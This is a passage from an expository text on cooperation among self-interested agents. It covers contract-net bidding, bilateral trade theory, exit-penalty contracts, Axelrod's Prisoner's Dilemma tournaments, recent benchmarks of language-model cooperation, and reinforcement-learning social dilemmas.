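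For example, a centre might be bidding on job J while it waits to hear about jobs K and L. If it wins neither, J adds 60 to its costs. K is on the same road, so with K alone J adds only 20. L fills the lorry, so with L alone J adds 90. With both, J adds 70. Sandholm calls it opportunistic to bid the lowest figure, 20, and safe to bid the highest, 90. An opportunistic bidder wins more contracts but loses money on some of them. A safe bidder avoids these losses, but it would not bid if the manager's maximum were 80, even if J would have added only 60 to its costs.

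In the experiment, the agents assumed that they would win none of their pending bids, because this made the calculation fast. On that assumption, the bid would be 60 and, with a maximum of 100, the price would be 80. If the centre then won L, it would have to do J at a cost of 90 and would lose 10. Sandholm's agents sometimes had to accept contracts at a loss, though other trades partly made up for them. When each agent could have only one announcement and one bid pending, every centre's costs fell steadily, but over more cycles.

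Sandholm argued that letting winners refuse an award would only move the problem to the manager. The manager would have to keep the delivery in its own plan until the winner confirmed, and its routes might change in the meantime.

A team with a common goal would still count the contract for J as a gain, because moving the job saves 100 and costs 90. It doesn't matter to the team which centre's accounts show the shortfall of 10.

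### Bidding above cost

In TRACONET, unlike in Smith's network, a contract brings money as well as work, and the bid helps to set the price. A delivery company therefore has a reason to lie about what a job would cost it, which is harder to check than a postman's letters. With a maximum price of 100 and a true cost of 60, the possible bids give these results:

| Contractor's bid | Price | Manager's gain | Contractor's gain |
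|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (honest) | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 95 | 5 | 35 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 39.5 |
| 110 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

TRACONET's announcements include the maximum, so a bidder can bid just below it and keep nearly the whole gain. A bidder that had to guess the maximum might ask for 110 and lose the deal. The main thing keeping bids down is the chance that another centre will bid lower.

The manager can misreport too. If it announces a maximum of 70 instead of 100, the price drops to 65 and its gain rises from 20 to 35. But it has to choose this figure without knowing the contractors' costs. If the lowest cost is 80, nobody bids, and the companies miss a trade worth 20.

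Sandholm thought that paying the winner what it bid would be closer to how competing companies do business. That rule would give bidders an even stronger reason to exaggerate their costs, because a centre that bid its true cost would gain nothing.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

When only two companies can make a trade, no pricing rule can generally remove the gain from misreporting without some other cost, just as none could for the language models that haggled over Craigslist and Amazon listings. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one seller, one buyer and a single indivisible item. In TRACONET the contractor is the seller, since it sells transport, and the manager is the buyer. In full, their theorem is that no trading rules can have all four of these properties:

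- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as it would without trading.
- Honesty is each side's best choice if the other side is honest.
- No outsider has to put money in.

The proof assumes that each side knows only its own value, that the two values are independent, and that each could lie anywhere within some range. The two ranges must overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile. Both sides also care only about their average gain in money, not about risk. The theorem covers haggling as well as formal reports, because any equilibrium of a bargaining procedure has an equivalent set of rules under which both sides report honestly.

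A different pricing rule would make honesty safe, but it requires outside money. The manager pays the cost that the contractor reports, and the contractor receives the saving that the manager reports. Neither can improve its own price by lying, and a lie can only prevent a good trade or cause a bad one. If the manager's true saving is 100 and the contractor's true cost is 60, the manager pays 60 and gains 40, while the contractor receives 100 and also gains 40. But the trade produces only 40 in total, so an outsider has to supply the other 40.

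Other rules do not avoid this expense. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) explains that all truthful rules that lead to the same trades give each side the same expected payoff, apart from a fixed sum. The designer could recover the subsidy by charging both sides a fixed fee, but then a company that expected to gain little would stay away.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculate the smallest subsidy that would work. If the saving and the cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the outsider would have to pay about 16.7 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trading efficiently.

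Without a subsidy, the two sides can do no better in this case than a game very like TRACONET's pricing. Each names a price without seeing the other's, and if the manager's is higher, they trade midway between the two. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, a contractor with cost *c* asks for ⅔*c* + 25, and a manager with saving *s* offers ⅔*s* + 8⅓. With a saving of 100 and a cost of 60, the contractor asks for 65, the manager offers 75, and they trade at 70. If the saving were only 80, the manager would offer about 62 and they would not trade, even though the trade would be worth 20.

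In this equilibrium the two sides trade only when the saving exceeds the cost by at least 25. About 44% of worthwhile trades therefore fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost. A common-goal team avoids this loss. Its nodes can report their true costs and make every worthwhile trade, because none of them benefits from a better price.

Efficient trade is sometimes possible when the theorem's conditions do not hold. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the item is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. At a fixed price of 2, they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and neither has a reason to lie. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can also trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough. Figueroa and Skreta find that efficient trade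 of two different goods is possible if each party owns one and the goods are worth more together than separately, or if one party owns both and they are worth less together.

Competition also helps. An earlier draft of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. TRACONET had many deliveries but only five centres, so these results do not apply to it directly. Each announcement also went only to centres that worked in the right area, so some jobs may have had just one possible contractor.

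### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Contractors can hide how hard they work as well as what the work costs them. A TRACONET contractor either makes a delivery or does not. *An overview of incentive contracting* (Kraus, 1996) deals with contractors that can also choose their level of effort, when the manager is too busy to watch them closely.

A manager could repay a contractor by helping with a later task, but the contractor may not need help, or may need help that the manager can't give. Kraus therefore proposes payments in money that depend on what the manager can observe. Suppose careful work costs a contractor 6 more than careless work and raises the chance of an on-time delivery from 70% to 90%. With a flat fee, the contractor makes more profit by being careless. If the manager adds a bonus of more than 30 for arriving on time, careful work raises the contractor's expected pay by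 more than 6, so being careful is more profitable.

To set such a bonus, the manager needs a result it can check and a fair idea of how effort affects that result. It also has to know what effort costs the contractor, or get the contractor to reveal it. A contractor that dislikes risk will want higher pay on average, because even careful work misses the bonus one time in ten. Somebody also has to make sure the manager pays.

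Incentive contracts therefore address a different problem from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem and do not overcome the limit it proves. Kraus designs each contract to maximise the manager's expected payoff, given that the contractor will act in its own interests. The resulting contract may not be best for the two together.

### Contracts with exit penalties

Self-interested contractors would object to Smith's rule that a manager can cancel a contract without paying, but fully binding contracts lead to losses like the one on job J. As a compromise, Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose letting either side leave the contract by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. A higher penalty means a stronger commitment.

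With exit penalties, each company decides for itself whether to leave a contract, and nobody has to verify the reason. Companies could instead write a contract that lists what happens if a lorry breaks down or a better job turns up. But such a list soon becomes too long, and a company might lie about events that only it can observe.

In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a manager expects another offer to do its job at a price between 0 and 100, averaging 50. The contractor expects an offer of other work that pays between 0 and 110, averaging 55. No binding price suits both, because the manager will not pay more than 50 and the contractor will not accept less than 55. But they can agree on a price of 52.5 if the manager can back out by paying a penalty of 30 and the contractor by paying 20. The manager then pays about 45.8 on average and the contractor earns about 61.7, including penalties,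 so both do better than by waiting for the other offers.

The manager and contractor still don't leave as often as they should. The contractor decides first, and it would earn more by leaving than by doing the job if its other offer is above 72.5. But it stays unless that offer is above about 87, because the manager might leave and pay it 30. If the contractor's other offer is 80 and the manager's is 30, for example, both stay in equilibrium, even though if the contractor left, it would end up with 60 instead of 52.5 and the manager would pay a net 10 instead of 52.5. Sandholm and Lesser prove that contracts with exit penalties can nevertheless match any binding contract in this setting, since a high enough penalty makes leaving pointless, and that such contracts often do better.

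Being able to leave contracts would also save TRACONET's centres computing time. Before each bid, an agent had to check that its vehicles could cope if it won every pending job, and some agents spent so long on this that they fell behind with incoming announcements. With the option to leave, they could bid on a rough estimate and do the careful calculation only after winning.

The size of the penalty matters. If it were 5, the centre that has to do J for 80 at a cost of 90 would pay it to halve its loss. But the manager would lose its gain of 20 and receive only 5, so the exit would do more harm than good. If the penalty were 20, and the centre did not hope for the manager to leave first, it would leave only if J cost it more than 100, which is exactly when the manager should do the job itself.

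In *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, An and Lesser (2011) let the two sides bargain over the penalties as well as the price, and found higher total welfare than with penalties set from outside. But bargaining does not guarantee the right penalty for J, because that penalty depends on how much the manager gains from the contract. Only the manager knows that amount, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

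## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, from Axelrod's tournaments to language models

An exit penalty works only if someone can make the departing company pay it. Two agents that expect to deal with each other many times may not need an enforcer, because each can punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this possibility by having the same two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly.

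In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod excluded nearly every remedy that Rosenschein, Sandholm and their colleagues relied on. His players cannot make binding agreements, pay each other or walk away, and they do not know how a partner has treated anyone else. They can only recognise a partner, remember their earlier rounds together and choose whether to cooperate in the next one.

### How much the future has to count

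Axelrod gives each round a weight *w* relative to the round before it. The weight is below 1 because players may care less about later payoffs and because they may never meet again. If they are perfectly patient, *w* is the chance of another round, and they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which also equals 1/(1 − *w*).

Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

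3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ ½.

The defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so for cooperation to hold, the next round must count at least half as much as this one. For patient players, this means the game must be expected to last at least two rounds.

Permanent retaliation is a harsh rule, since a single defection ends cooperation forever. The best-known milder rule is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A player can try to exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Each defection gains 2, but tit for tat retaliates in the next round, when the player gets 0 instead of 3. Alternating therefore does no better than steady cooperation when 3*w* ≥ 2, or *w* ≥ ⅔. This is a stricter condition than the one for constant defection, which does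 better than steady cooperation only if *w* is below ½. Axelrod proves that if neither of these strategies beats steady cooperation against tit for tat, no other strategy does. Two players who both use tit for tat are then in equilibrium, even though nobody enforces cooperation and neither player cares about the other.

Both thresholds compare differences between one player's own payoffs, so multiplying all of that player's payoffs by ten leaves both thresholds unchanged. This argument therefore doesn't require the common unit that Kalai and Kalai's split does.

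Cooperation in the repeated game requires that the players not know which round will be the last. If they both know, they will both defect in that round, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Their choices in the second-last round then can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation also weakens when one side seems likely to disappear. Axelrod quotes an account of failing manufacturers whose best customers stop paying their bills, claiming faulty goods or late delivery, once they no longer expect to need the supplier.

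### The two tournaments

The theory leaves open which strategy a player should choose, since the best strategy depends on the partner's. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) invited experts to submit programs to a tournament. He received 14 entries from game theorists in psychology, economics, political science, sociology and mathematics. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, the simplest program submitted, won. It came from Anatol Rapoport, one of the two game theorists whose appeal to common sense Rosenschein and Genesereth later criticised.

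Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. Nice programs did well largely because they did well with one another. Other programs could lose points by provoking retaliation. One of them, Joss, played like tit for tat but defected 10% of the time after its partner cooperated. Against tit for tat, Joss first defected unprovoked in round 6, and the two then took turns retaliating. After Joss defected unprovoked again in round 25, both defected in every remaining round. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

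The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries. The entrants included professors and computer hobbyists, one of whom was ten years old, and all had access to Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament. To keep them from knowing which round would be last, Axelrod announced that each move would have a 0.346% chance of ending the game, which makes *w* about 0.997. In practice he drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom 15.

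Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common in later tournaments. Harrington, the only program in the top 15 that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations while it had weak programs to exploit. It declined as those programs died out, and had vanished by the thousandth generation.

Axelrod concluded that tit for tat succeeded because it was nice, retaliated at once, forgave after one punishment and was easy for other programs to understand. He also advised players not to envy a partner's success. Tit for tat won the tournaments by getting a good result with almost everyone, even though it can never outscore its partner in a single game, because it never defects more often than the partner does.

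### Equilibria that are bad or unequal

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone else always defects, a player can do no better than to defect as well, however large *w* is. Axelrod's reply is that a small group can break out of this equilibrium when its members meet one another often enough. With *w* at 0.9, constant defectors earn 10 points from each other. A tit-for-tat player earns only 9 from a defector but 30 from another tit-for-tat player. If *p* is the share of its games that it plays with its own kind, it does better than the defectors when

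30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

that is, when *p* is above about 5%. A lone newcomer has no such chance.

Some equilibria keep most of the gains from cooperation but divide them unfairly. Suppose a strong player alternates between defecting and cooperating, and threatens to defect for good if the weaker player ever defects. The weaker player alternates between 0 and 3 by submitting, and would get 1 in every round by rebelling. Axelrod calculates that submitting is better for the weaker player when *w* is above ½. Over a long game, the strong player averages 4 and the weaker one 1.5. Both this arrangement and equal cooperation, which gives each player 3, are Pareto-efficient, so repetition turns a social dilemma into what Stastny and colleagues call a bargaining problem.

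### A field that suited the winner

Tit for tat's victories also depended on who entered. Axelrod found three programs that would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted them. One was tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. He had sent it to contestants as a sample. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. That tournament included Tester, a program that defected in the first round to see which programs were easy to take advantage of. Tester never defected twice in a row against tit for two tats, so it was never punished. Tester finished 46th, but it lowered the scores of the forgiving programs it exploited.

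Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code for the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a version of tit for tat that could escape cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod had run his tournament only once, so different random numbers might well have produced a different winner. Knight and colleagues also added newer strategies and found that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat. Several little-known entries did well against more varied opponents and when moves were subject to random error.

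### Mistakes and extortion

Errors are a particular problem for tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. If both err at the same rate, however small, in the long run they will spend equal time in all four outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25.

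Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread its partner's last move, and tit for tat still won. But this shows only that it did better than the other programs in that tournament. A more forgiving program can recover from mistakes, and if future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, it can overlook up to one defection in three and still deter defection. Defecting gains a player 2 points, and retaliation takes away 3, so its partner must retaliate at least two times in three to cancel the gain.

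A program can also exploit its partner's interest in cooperating. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores. With the usual payoffs, where mutual defection earns each player 1, it can ensure that its average exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does. To do this, it never cooperates after a round in which both defected, and it sometimes defects even after both cooperated. A partner that always cooperates averages about 1.91, while the extorting program averages 3.73. The partner still does better than it would by always defecting, which would leave both with 1. The extorting program relies on a partner that adapts, and two such programs playing each other end up with 1 each.

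The thresholds of ½ and ⅔ still hold despite these objections, because they only state when a punishment is large enough to deter. The advice to cooperate first, retaliate and then forgive also holds, at least against a mix of strategies in a game likely to last many rounds. But tit for tat is not the best strategy in general, because Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every partner when the future matters enough.

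### A shared lake

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments followed fixed rules written in advance. A language model can read a description of almost any game and decide what to do, so researchers can test the same agent in many kinds of dilemma.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues did an early experiment of this kind in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In their simulation, GovSim, five agents shared a renewable resource, such as a lake containing 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. The five agents could each catch 10 tons a month without reducing the stock over time, but each could gain in the short run by taking more. Most of the models tested fished the lake empty. Even the most successful model sustained the resource for all twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs.

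Piatti and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents not working out how their catch would affect the lake. Future payoffs can restrain an agent only if it anticipates them. Groups did better when the agents could talk and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These results describe the models of 2024, and later models have a different weakness.

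### Comparing reasons to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma; a three-player public goods game; a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return; and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

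When the models played each game only once, the newer ones nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation an equilibrium.

In the repetition condition, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In the reputation condition, each player met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. Reputation can work like repetition, because a player that defects against one partner may lose the cooperation of the next. But a record of defections can be misleading, since the player may have been punishing other defectors. In one version, players therefore also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

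The other two arrangements involve commitment. A mediator plays for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. Under a contract, particular moves trigger payments between the players. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The first column averages over all pairings of models. The last column shows the result of a simulation, like Axelrod's, in which models that score well become more common.

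| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation: fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these can support full cooperation if the players see enough of the history and expect enough further rounds, but constant defection is also an equilibrium. The large differences therefore come from how the models played. Repetition raised the average from 0.07 to 0.59 without anyone having to enforce a promise. Contracts raised it further, but they relied on the simulator to guarantee every payment.

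Contracts also divided the gains unequally. The version of Gemini that did not reason before answering averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A firm's agent might therefore reach an agreement whose terms are bad for the firm.

The last column is encouraging, but it describes a population in which users have moved to the models that earn most, so poor players such as GPT-4o have become rare. The first column is the better guide to today's mixed population, because a company can change its own agent but not those of its trading partners.

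The weak results for reputation are the most surprising, because people rely so much on reviews and references. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Giving them the fuller history made the results slightly worse, and so did raising the chance of further rounds, which should have helped. Their written reasons suggest that they were often unsure what their changing partners intended. In a marketplace of language-model agents, publishing every trader's record may therefore help much less than game theory suggests, at least until models get better at using the records.

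### Unfamiliar partners

In Axelrod's tournaments and in *CoopEval*, players know which move counts as cooperation. Outside such games, an agent may first have to find out what its partners would regard as helpful. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 contest that tested this. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, such as the agent's memory and its method of planning.

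The agents took part in five kinds of text-based story. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends who had other favourites, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played games such as Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show. A submitted agent was sometimes in the majority, alongside copies of itself, and sometimes in the minority among agents with a different strategy. The teams could practise on public examples, but the final 14 scenarios and the partners in them were new.

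The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible result in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent that tried to act rationally. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline. An agent that only responds to others, as tit for tat does, would lack it. For instance, a worker who wants to strike gains little by waiting to see who else walks out, and has to convince enough colleagues to join.

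The low average is a poor guide to current agents, because Gemma 2 was a small model even by 2024 standards and sometimes produced meaningless output. Several teams also said that their agents had scored much better in the practice scenarios than in the final. Smith and colleagues suggest that those agents may have been overfitted to the practice scenarios. An agent's good record with known partners can overstate how well it will cooperate with strangers.

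### Partners that are too much alike

In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, identical agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their total reward. This happened even though identical agents should have the least trouble predicting one another. By contrast, the 1986 work on cooperation without communication relied on likeness between agents to avoid mutual defection.

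Anthropic describes the defection in a single sentence and gives neither the payoffs nor the number of rounds, so readers can't tell whether the agents defected because the game was about to end. It attributes the defection to the tendency of copies of one model to act alike. That similarity leads to cooperation only if each agent takes it into account. If each agent instead reasons that defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the others do, they will all defect.

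Simultaneous defection is also the hardest kind to recover from. If only one of two tit-for-tat players defects, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round. If both defect at once, each keeps copying the other's defection, and they get 1 point per round until one cooperates by mistake. A population of copies of one model may therefore need more forgiving strategies than a mixed one.

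### Cooperation that pays and cooperation from training

A language model may cooperate because it expects to gain, as Axelrod's theory assumes, or because its training has made it agreeable. In the second case, its cooperation was partly designed in, even when it acts for a self-interested owner. A high rate of cooperation alone does not show which reason applies.

Cooperation rates among language models are easy to misinterpret. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 15 rounds with the usual payoffs and could send each other messages. They cooperated 89% to 95% of the time, right up to the last round. The first version of the paper compared this with the constant defection that theory predicts when players know which round is last. But the prompts had not told the models when the game would end. The revised version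 points out that cooperating is an equilibrium if the models expected the game to go on long enough, so the same rates could mean that they departed from the theory or that they followed it.

A better experiment changes the game so that a player no longer scores highest by cooperating. The table lists three such changes to a game with the usual payoffs, a tit-for-tat partner and an 80% chance of another round.

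| Change | If the agent cooperates because it pays | If training made it agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round falls to 25% | It always defects | It still cooperates |
| Partner is sure to cooperate whatever happens | It always defects | It still cooperates |
| Payoff for mutual cooperation falls from 3 to 2.6 | It alternates | It still cooperates |

In the last case, defecting gains 2.4 and loses 2.6 in the next round, so steady cooperation with a tit for tat player is worthwhile only if *w* is at least about 0.92. A change in stakes affects a self-interested agent's best choice only if it alters the ratio of this gain to this loss. Multiplying every payoff by ten would make the game look more important without changing that choice.

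*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the expected length of the game and found that Google's and OpenAI's models responded in opposite ways. When the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%, the rate at which Google's Gemini resumed cooperation after being exploited fell from 3.4% to 1.7%, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving. At a 75% chance of ending, which puts *w* at 0.25 and below both thresholds, Gemini always defected and OpenAI's model always cooperated. Gemini behaved as if it cooperated only when doing so raised its own payoff. The OpenAI model's behaviour is hard to explain by self-interest. One plausible reason is that it was trained to be agreeable, but misunderstanding the game could have the same effect.

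Smaller changes in the horizon are less informative. Tewolde and colleagues found that models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma behaved much the same whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both thresholds are a 50% chance of another round, so cooperation could be worthwhile in all three cases and a self-interested agent had no need to change its behavior. Their comparison of one-round and repeated games is stronger evidence, because the same models defected in the first and often cooperated in the second, which agreeableness alone would not explain. In a repeated trust game, *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the expected length from about 3 to 20 rounds. Most models scored highest at around 13 rounds, where cooperation was also close to its peak, but longer games helped some models and hurt others. A simple calculation of future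 gains would not produce that pattern.

*SODE* (2026) paired models with both extortionate and generous partners. The models that responded most to their partner's strategy cut their cooperation sharply after a betrayal, and their games tended to end near mutual defection. With generous partners, they mostly reached mutual cooperation. A Llama model tended to cooperate as much or more after a betrayal. That would make it easy to extort, but it might also help the model recover from an accidental defection.

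An agent may also cooperate for neither reason. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, GPT-4o sometimes identified the move that was better whatever the others did, but then picked a move at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Models' training data also includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may repeat the textbook advice without working out whether it applies. Experimenters could check for this by presenting the same payoffs as an unfamiliar business problem.

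Instructions complicate the comparison further. A model that defects after a prompt tells it to maximise its own points is following instructions, as it was trained to do. To find out what it does by default, an experimenter would have to describe the payoffs without giving it a goal, then repeat the game with an owner's instruction to earn as much as possible. If the model still cooperates after the instruction, even when another round is unlikely, the owner earns less because of a preference that the model's developer gave it.

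## Learning agents rewarded for their own results or for the group's

A language model's agreeableness is partly a by-product of its training, but in simpler learning agents a designer can set the concern for others directly, as a number in a formula. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. The designer decides what earns reward, so agents in the same game can learn to pursue their own results, the group's results or a mixture of the two.

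### How much concern is enough

Another way to write Hao and colleagues' mixture of private and shared payoffs is to add *w* times the partner's payoff to the agent's own. Here *w* measures concern for the partner instead of the weight of the future, from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for a member of a common-goal team. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's reward becomes:

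| Agent, partner | Formula | *w* = 0 | *w* = ½ | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 + 3*w* | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 5*w* | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 + *w* | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If an agent counts each of its partner's points as *w* of its own, cooperating with a defector is at least as good as defecting when 5*w* ≥ 1 + *w*, or *w* ≥ ¼. Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good when 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ ⅔. The first threshold is lower because an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives its partner 4, while one that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and gives its partner only 3. Between the two thresholds, the game is Chicken, in which each agent does best by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator.

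How much an agent must care about the others before cooperating is worthwhile depends on the game. Suppose five players can each put 1 into a pot, which is then tripled and shared equally among them. A player who contributes gets back 0.6, and so loses 0.4, while the other four gain 2.4 in total. Contributing is therefore worthwhile for a player who values each other player's gain at least one-sixth as much as its own.

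*SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test games, expresses the mixture as an exchange in which each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, *w* equals (1 − *s*)/*s*, so agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can keep up to 60% of their rewards and still cooperate. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses this largest share to measure how severe a dilemma is. When a game is too complicated to calculate this share, the method starts by training selfish agents, then gradually increases the portion of their rewards they share until they begin to act for the group.

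### Selfish learners in Gathering and Wolfpack

Cooperating is a single move in the tables above. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which cooperating takes many steps, so an agent must learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. To test whether such a game is a social dilemma, they play some cooperative and some defecting policies against one another and enter the average scores in a two-by-two table. If the scores form a social dilemma in the broad sense, with greed, fear or both, they call the game a sequential social dilemma.

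In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if hits removed the rival for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful.

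In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when this team bonus was higher or the distance was longer. Some wolves found each other first and then went hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behavior is harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. More capable learners are therefore not generally more cooperative or more selfish.

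Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, removing a rival brings apples only later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. Axelrod found that giving more weight to the future favors cooperation, but his argument depends on players anticipating retaliation, and Leibo's agents treated each other as part of the environment.

### Guilt and envy

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tried to make such agents cooperate by changing their rewards. They used two five-agent games that researchers were still using in 2026. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. In either game,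 an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

Hughes and colleagues took their formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

reward = own payoff − *α* × others' average lead over the agent − *β* × the agent's average lead over others

They compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. Because agents earn points at different times, each lead is the difference between two running totals in which older points gradually count for less.

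In the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt works differently from *w* and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 − 5*β*. Once *β* reaches 0.4, that is no better than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Against a defector, it still does better to defect, because cooperating would earn it nothing and put it behind the other agent.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents solved the problem, with two of them consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. Envy did not help, because fining an agent for idleness does not teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined those that took too many. However, the fines destroyed much of what the group had gained.

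Part of the effect came from timing. The damage from overharvesting appears long after the act, so trial-and-error learners have trouble connecting the two. The penalties for guilt and envy arrive immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. A social preference can therefore help even an agent that would gain from cooperating in the long run but has not yet learned this.

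### When everyone gets the group's reward

Concern for others helps, but giving every agent the whole group's reward hides who contributed. Suppose six agents pick ten apples each while a seventh does nothing. All seven receive a reward of 60, so the idle agent learns to associate doing nothing with a reward of 60. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues add that such misleading rewards become a bigger problem as the group grows.

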